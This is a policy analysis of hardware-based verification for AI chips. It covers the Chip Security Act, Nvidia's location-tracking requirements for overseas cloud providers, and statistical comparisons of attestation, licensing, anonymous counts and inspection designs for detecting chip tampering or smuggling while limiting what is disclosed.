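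Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and expected the text within days. Congress had not published it by 4 December, so it was unclear which of the June limits had survived. Some form of the Act will very likely become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

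### China's suspicions and Nvidia's denial

The proposal had consequences long before it was close to becoming law. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence of a back door. In the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

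The regulator may have had other motives, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the episode shows that an operator abroad may respond to what a chip could do later rather than what it does now. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing also objected when senators moved to add the three export bills to the defence bill.

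Nvidia answered on 5 August 2025 with a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, entitled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He argued that attackers could also use any permanent way in. He rejected some people's comparison of a kill switch in AI chips to the features that find or erase a lost phone, because those features are optional software that the phone's owner controls. Nvidia did support monitoring software, as long as the customer knew about it and consented.

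### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional for customers when the company announced it in December 2025. That choice narrowed during 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delay and server data together to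 check whether chips are where they should be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that such checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to identify the building in a region with only one large data centre.

In about a year, a voluntary tool therefore became a condition of doing business, before any law required it. Neoclouds know the software is there, so it is not a secret back door. But their consent means much less if they would lose their supply of chips by refusing. The requirement also makes Foster's account more believable, since Nvidia would be unlikely to impose a tool it considered unworkable.

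Over the same period, regulators became interested in who uses chips as well as where they are. Chinese companies could get around the export rules by renting chips in other countries, so a chip could be where its licence said and still be used by a customer the rules were meant to exclude. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring overseas data centres to get a licence if they supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That limit is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, which score roughly 15,800 points each.

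A data centre can't tell from a location check whether it has reached that limit. It has to know who its customers are, where they are headquartered and how much capacity they use. Less than two weeks later, Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relayed a report that Nvidia wanted customer lists, with each customer's capacity needs, before it would allocate chips. Nvidia declined to comment. It may also have had commercial reasons, because a company with too few chips to sell would want to know which demand is real.

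None of this required changing a chip's firmware, because Nvidia used its control over supply and Commerce used its licensing powers. Limiting chips to sending a single "intact" bit would not have protected neoclouds from a demand for their customer lists.

### How likely is expansion?

These cases cannot show how often narrow checks are withdrawn, stay narrow or grow, because some outcomes get more attention than others. People remember Clipper and Apple's photo scanning because there was a public fight, and a public fight makes withdrawal more likely. Hardly anyone writes about a check that stayed narrow for 20 years, or about one that grew through an unpublished contract.

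These cases are more useful as evidence of how expansion happens. A system is easier to expand if it can accept new targets cheaply, as BT found. An AI chip with updatable firmware can do this, especially if it can already read the data it processes.

Monitoring expands faster when one chipmaker or regulator is the sole issuer, because it can change the terms without persuading anybody else, as Nvidia did with its monitoring tool. Google needed rival browser makers to cooperate, and they did not. Requiring several states to approve each change would create a similar obstacle to wider monitoring of AI chips, at least while those states disagreed.

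Stored records attract new uses even when the equipment stays the same. Rehman wants the Chip Security Act to make the location record compulsory, partly because the record could help verify compliance with a future AI treaty. That may well be a good use, but it is a second purpose, proposed before any record exists. Let's Encrypt dealt with this risk by ending the queries, so that a government could no longer order it to start recording them.

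Repeated reviews also make it more likely that a check will eventually be widened. The Chip Security Act would require a review within two years and another in each of the following three years. Suppose an authority has a 5% chance each year of widening a check, and never narrows it again. The chance that it will have widened the check within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The 5% is only an illustration, but the example shows why operators who buy hardware to use for many years worry about small annual risks.

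Not every review expands the checks, though. The Act lost its explicit reference to checking workloads, and Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened its deadlines. But companies don't reliably defend their customers' privacy, because their interests change. Tracking threatened Nvidia's sales in 2025, when China was questioning the company about back doors. By late 2026 smuggling had become the greater threat to Nvidia's position in Washington, and the company imposed tracking on its customers.

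The people with the most influence over the Act have the least reason to resist its expansion. The Act does not cover chips inside the United States, so a wider rule would not affect American operators and voters. It would affect a neocloud in Malaysia, which has no representation in Congress. The neocloud could object through its own government or buy chips from another country, if it could find any that were good enough.

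## Which hybrid discloses least while still catching tampering?

If altered chips send exactly the same messages as intact ones, an authority can't tell them apart, however many messages it collects. A hybrid that catches tampering therefore has to disclose something, and statistics gives a lower limit on how much.

### The lower limit

Suppose P gives the probability of each possible message when a chip is intact, and Q gives the probabilities after someone has tampered with it. The total variation distance between P and Q is half the sum of the differences:

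distance = ½ × Σ |P(message) − Q(message)|

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 1 if intact and altered chips never send the same message. Whatever rule the authority uses to raise an alarm,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance.

Any rule specifies which messages raise an alarm. The detection rate is the chance that an altered chip sends one of those messages, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that an intact chip does. The gap between the two rates is largest, and equals the distance, when the alarm messages are exactly those that altered chips send more often than intact chips do.

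For example, suppose an intact chip replies on 99% of days, while a chip that destroyed its key when someone opened it never replies. The distance is ½ × (0.99 + 0.99) = 0.99. An authority that treats silence as an alarm catches every opened chip and wrongly suspects 1% of the intact ones, which is the best any rule could do. But if an attacker disables the compute cap and leaves the key working, the chip still replies on 99% of days. The distance is then 0, and checking replies finds tampered chips no better than picking chips at random.

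The inequality supports only a weak version of Ansari's claim that perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension". The messages have to vary with tampering, but not with the work on the chips, the customers or the hours of use.

In principle, one bit is enough to report whether all 10,000 chips in a fleet are intact. A year of daily reports would come to 365 bits, or 46 bytes. The combined claims that Petrie and colleagues propose could supply this bit, as could the portable auditor's single code. The authority would still have to trust whatever computed it. The check would also have to allow for some missing replies, because if 1% of the chips are offline on an ordinary day, "all 10,000 replied" will almost never be true.

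### Four failures

Tampering can leave a chip in several different states, and a message that exposes one may hide another.

| Failure | Attestation | Renewable licence | Readable log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Detects it | Limits it if the next licence requires new firmware; otherwise misses it | Detects it at the next inspection, if a separate device writes the log |
| Copied device key | Misses it, unless the original and the copy both reply | Misses it | Misses it, because the copy can sign a false log |
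| Enforcement disabled, key still works | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if a separate device writes the log |
| Chip moved or stolen | Detects it if the chip falls silent or replies too slowly for its stated location | Limits it if the licence names the chip | Misses it until an inspector looks for the chip |

A copied key does the most damage because it can hide the other failures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies key extraction as the main security problem for location checks that rely on attestation. Smugglers could leave a small device with the copied key in the permitted data centre and take the chip abroad. The identity, firmware fingerprint and signal delay would all look right.

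A chip with a working key but a disabled cap is hard to find. Finding one requires evidence from outside the disabled mechanism, such as readings from a separate power meter, a record of network traffic or an inspector's test.

### Silence needs a number

A missing reply is a warning only if the authority knows a reply was due. If an operator with 10,000 chips declared only 9,990 and nobody else has counted them, 9,990 replies look like a full set.

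Nobody today has a complete count of AI chips by owner. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that exporters and US officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds AI chips after export. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

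Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers just 15% of the chips, though Epoch AI looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, so a state could not expect to find much smaller fleets this way.

New chips are easier to count, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need and one, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging. An authority could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to the first buyer. After that, it would need an up-to-date inventory. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that US export records add up shipments over time and don't show what is at a site now. Only foreign data centres with a special authorisation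 must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

The count must also allow for broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate a fleet of 10,000 would lose about 45 a year, so an operator that could simply declare chips broken could remove that many without raising suspicion. Handing the broken chips over to the authority would prevent this.

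### Five designs for 10,000 chips

The table compares five designs over a year, assuming the authority starts with a correct count. With one-way calendar licences, the authority sends out files that expire on a set date and receives nothing back. Anonymous counted replies are attestations that hide the chip's identity but reveal a key that someone has used too often. The readiness column relies mainly on Ansari's ratings, but Ansari does not rate anonymous replies.

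| Design | What the authority learns | Which failures show | What the operator must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified daily attestation | 3.65 million records of identity, firmware, address and time, which reveal purchases, outages and many moves | Altered firmware; a silent chip; a copied key if both chips reply | The authority to protect and delete the records | In commercial use; needs research to withstand a hostile state |
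| Metered licences | How long each chip ran, and often when it restarted | None directly; a stolen chip stops when its licences run out | The authority to keep renewing, and to keep usage data secret | Designs exist; enforcement in hardware needs research |
| One-way calendar licences | The list of chips, if licences name them; otherwise almost nothing | None; a stolen chip stops at the expiry date if licences name chips | The authority to keep issuing licences | Needs research, especially on a secure clock |
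| Anonymous counted replies | How many chips replied each day | Altered firmware; missing chips; a key used more than once a day | The cryptography, and that replies contain no hidden data | Published methods, but no AI chip has them |
| Sealed logs with random inspection | 365 short fingerprints of the site's log, plus what inspectors see and the entries they open | Anything the inspector can recognise, including disabled enforcement | The inspectors, and whoever can demand the log | Inspection is possible now; trustworthy logs need research |

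One-way licences disclose least, but they don't expose any tampering. Metered licences are the worst of the five, because they reveal how much each chip runs and still can't show that anyone has altered the chip. They are useful for stopping stolen chips from running, but a calendar licence that names the chip can do this without measuring anything.

Among the designs that expose tampering, anonymous counts disclose least. The authority receives 365 numbers instead of 3.65 million records, and it can detect more kinds of failure than it could with a licence. But an anonymous count misses a chip whose cap someone has disabled without damaging the key. Of the five designs, only inspection has a good chance of finding that chip.

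### How many chips must inspectors check?

If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered, each inspection misses with probability 1 − *f*, and the probability that every inspection misses is the product of these probabilities. If 1% of the chips are altered, 300 inspections find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 0.1% are altered, the same 95% chance takes about 3,000 inspections, or about 2,600 in a fleet of 10,000 if inspectors never check the same chip twice.

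This result holds only if inspectors choose from a complete list of chips, the operator cannot predict the choice or swap the chips, and altered chips stay altered until the inspectors come. If inspectors check 25 chips a month, an operator who alters 1% of the chips for one month and then replaces them would escape detection 78% of the time.

Rehman notes that the committee's version of the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Advance warning matters. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then sent them to China.

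The most demanding assumption is that an inspector will recognise an altered chip. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, 300 inspections have about a 78% chance of detecting 1% tampering, and 600 are needed to restore the chance to 95%. A 2026 US indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of hiding that servers had gone to China by using non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who read only the stickers would not have detected the replicas, even after repeated visits.

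Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then having a powered-on chip attest to its identity. This would expose a replica but not a disabled cap. To detect a disabled cap, the inspector could set a test cap of 10¹⁷ operations, which a chip performing 10¹⁵ a second reaches in 100 seconds, and see whether the chip stops. The test would disclose nothing about the operator's work. It would miss the tampering if the operator could switch the cap back on for the visit, so inspectors would still need to take some chips to a laboratory.

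If the test wrongly flags 1% of intact chips, 300 inspections of a fleet with no altered chips will produce at least one alarm 95% of the time. If 1% of the chips are altered, they will do so more than 99% of the time. By the earlier inequality, getting at least one alarm is therefore almost worthless as evidence of tampering, so inspectors need to recheck flagged chips with a slower, more reliable test.

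### How many altered chips would matter?

An authority should be able to detect the smallest number of altered chips that would let an operator break the rule, which is not always 1% of the chips.

Suppose opening a chip always destroys its key. Intact chips will then not exchange data with the opened chip, so the operator has to do the whole forbidden run on altered chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations within a year needs about 3,200 chips, or 32% of the fleet. Eight random inspections would find at least one altered chip with 95% probability. With a cap of 10²⁴ operations, 32 altered chips would be enough, and inspectors would need to check about 900 chips for the same probability.

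Far more inspections are needed if the key survives tampering, because a single altered chip could sign a receipt that understates how much compute a model has used. Intact chips would then keep training that model past the cap. Finding the altered chip with 95% probability would take 9,500 inspections, almost the whole fleet.

An enclosure that reliably destroys the key could therefore protect privacy better than any change to the messages, by cutting inspections from thousands to eight. Petrie and Aarne think that checking past conduct requires only that tampering with a large number of chips would be noticed. For promises about future use, they want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently, because an operator willing to break the rule openly would not mind leaving evidence.

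### What a visit discloses

Inspections catch the most kinds of tampering, but they may reveal more than attestations would in a year. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first supplies its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and its shipping records. Inspectors then take photographs marked with the time and place and upload them to a government database. They would see the size of the site, its equipment and some of its staff, regardless of which chips they came to check.

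A tampering check doesn't need all of this. The inspectors could draw serial numbers on arrival, have staff bring those chips to a separate room, and take away only the result. They would still need a way to confirm that the chips came from the racks.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. The authority picks serial numbers from a registry and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. This reveals nothing about the inside of the data centre, and the authority can take its time examining the chips. The owner has to trust that the chips come back unmodified or stop using them for sensitive work.

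Avellar and Grunewald expect such requests to add only a small fraction to the chips that data centres already replace. That may be true if the aim is to deter smuggling with a few requests, since eight would hardly matter. But a programme large enough to find tampering in 1% of chips would be a noticeable burden, because its 300 requests a year would be more than six times the 45 ordinary replacements in a fleet of 10,000.

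### Inspecting when replies are missing

An authority could avoid most visits by counting anonymous replies and inspecting only when too few arrive. How well this works depends on how many chips are normally offline.

If each intact chip has a 1% chance of being offline on a given day, independently of the others, about 100 replies will be missing, and the number will usually vary by about ten either way. The total variation distance shows how much one day's count can reveal:

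| Chips removed or opened | Distance between the daily counts |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 0.04 |
| 10 | About 0.38 |
| 100 | Almost 1 |

A daily count would reveal the loss of 100 chips at once, but would barely show the loss of one. Real outages can also happen in groups, since one cooling failure can stop hundreds of chips. This would make the count vary more than if chips failed independently, so tampering would be harder to detect.

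A monthly count is less noisy. If each chip has to reply only once a month, an outage of a day or a week doesn't affect the count. Only permanent losses reduce it, and these would be about four chips a month at the replacement rate above. If the operator hands over each dead chip, the authority can subtract it from the expected total and notice even one unexplained absence.

The authority would then receive 12 numbers a year and about 45 broken chips, but detection would be slower. If someone opened a chip the day after it replied on 1 March, it would first be missing from April's count, almost two months later. That delay may be acceptable for a cap of 10²⁶ operations, which the whole fleet would need about 116 days to reach, but it is too long for a rule that a few chips could break in a week.

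An inspector can find out on site which chips are missing without the authority learning the identities of the others. Each chip present would identify itself to a device the inspector had brought, which would check the replies against the list and display only the serial numbers of chips that had not replied.

An operator who knew that a full count always prevented a visit would try to disable the cap without damaging the key. The authority therefore needs some random inspections even when every reply arrives. A monthly anonymous count, a few random inspections and a targeted visit when replies are missing would cover all four failures with very little routine disclosure. This combination is weakest against a key moved to another device, because only an inspection of that particular chip would show the substitution.

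Chipmakers would first have to add the anonymous replies. Until they do, a local verifier could produce a similar count. This would be a sealed device on the operator's site that checks the identified replies and passes on only the total, and the authority would have to be able to trust it to do so.

### A domestic regulator

A domestic regulator usually knows who its large operators are and can fine them or take them to court. Ansari expects companies trying to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties to attack mainly the software rather than the chip. If so, altered firmware is the most likely failure, and attestation is good at detecting it.

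Sealed logs with random inspection are probably the best near-term design. Inspectors would check the firmware during their visits, so the regulator would not need to receive those attestations every day. A court can settle disputes over what inspectors may open. Thirty inspections a year would have only a 26% chance of detecting tampering at a 1% rate, but a large enough fine could still make cheating not worth the risk.

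Anonymous counts would rank first once chips supported them, because they would make most visits unnecessary. Identified daily attestation would rank third. One-way licences could distribute security updates alongside any of these, but metered licences would give a domestic regulator a lot of unnecessary information about how chips are used.

### An export-control agency

An export-control agency worries most about moved or stolen chips and usually needs to know which buyer is responsible, so identified location checks rank first at present. Avellar and Grunewald recommend signal-delay checks as a continuous first test, video inspections as occasional confirmation, and site visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers.

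This is a form of escalation, but it starts from identified messages. It also misses chips in warehouses or on ships, which cannot reply until someone installs them. Calendar licences that name each chip would help, since a chip stolen in transit could not run for long. They rank second because they limit theft without revealing how anyone uses the chips.

Nvidia is already combining remote checks with visits. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company will send inspectors to overseas cloud providers as well as requiring its tracking software. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits, so the data may not stay with Nvidia.

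The agency could later replace much of this with anonymous counts for each buyer. If a company in Malaysia had bought 2,400 chips, the agency would expect 2,400 anonymous claims that a chip was in the permitted area. It already knows the buyer and the number from the export records, so it would learn almost nothing new from a full count. If the claims stopped, it would know whom to investigate. Sealed logs of a chip's work rank lower for this purpose because they don't show where the chip is.

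### Rival states

Rival states have to assume that the other side can copy keys, disable enforcement on its own chips and perhaps corrupt them in the factory. They may also treat their chip counts as military secrets. In that setting, a signed message from a chip is weak evidence, however little it discloses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that on-chip verification faces severe, unsolved hardware security problems.

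Sealed logs and inspection therefore rank first, as long as something other than the chip writes the log. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every wire that carries information between a data centre's AI cluster and the outside world. The taps record hashes of the traffic. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a separate facility, which checks it without exposing it to the rival state.

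The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, and the two sides choose random numbers jointly. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would not stop a hidden training run, but they should make it very hard to send the results out over the wires without leaving a record. Inspectors would still have to look for untapped wires, or for someone carrying the results out on a drive.

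Harack and colleagues forecast that rules for data-centre computing could become verifiable within a few years. Their assumptions are pessimistic, including that militaries use AI for secret work and that a treaty covers even those uses. New chips may take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, counting from when a chipmaker starts work. States that need an agreement sooner would have to add equipment around existing chips.

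Anonymous counts would rank second, for sites whose size both states had agreed to disclose. Licences from a rival would rank last, since neither state would want the other to be able to stop its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a form of offline licensing that removes the threat of a shutdown by giving the other side no veto, but it still lets that side see what is happening.

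None of the five designs finds chips that a state never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous AI requires less compute, finding hidden chips will become impossible before controlling known ones does. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

Where checks give too little assurance, states could turn the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require this, with inspectors or other approved methods confirming that the chips stayed off. The operator would lose the use of its hardware, but inspectors would learn little beyond how many chips there were and where, because idle chips have no current work to expose.
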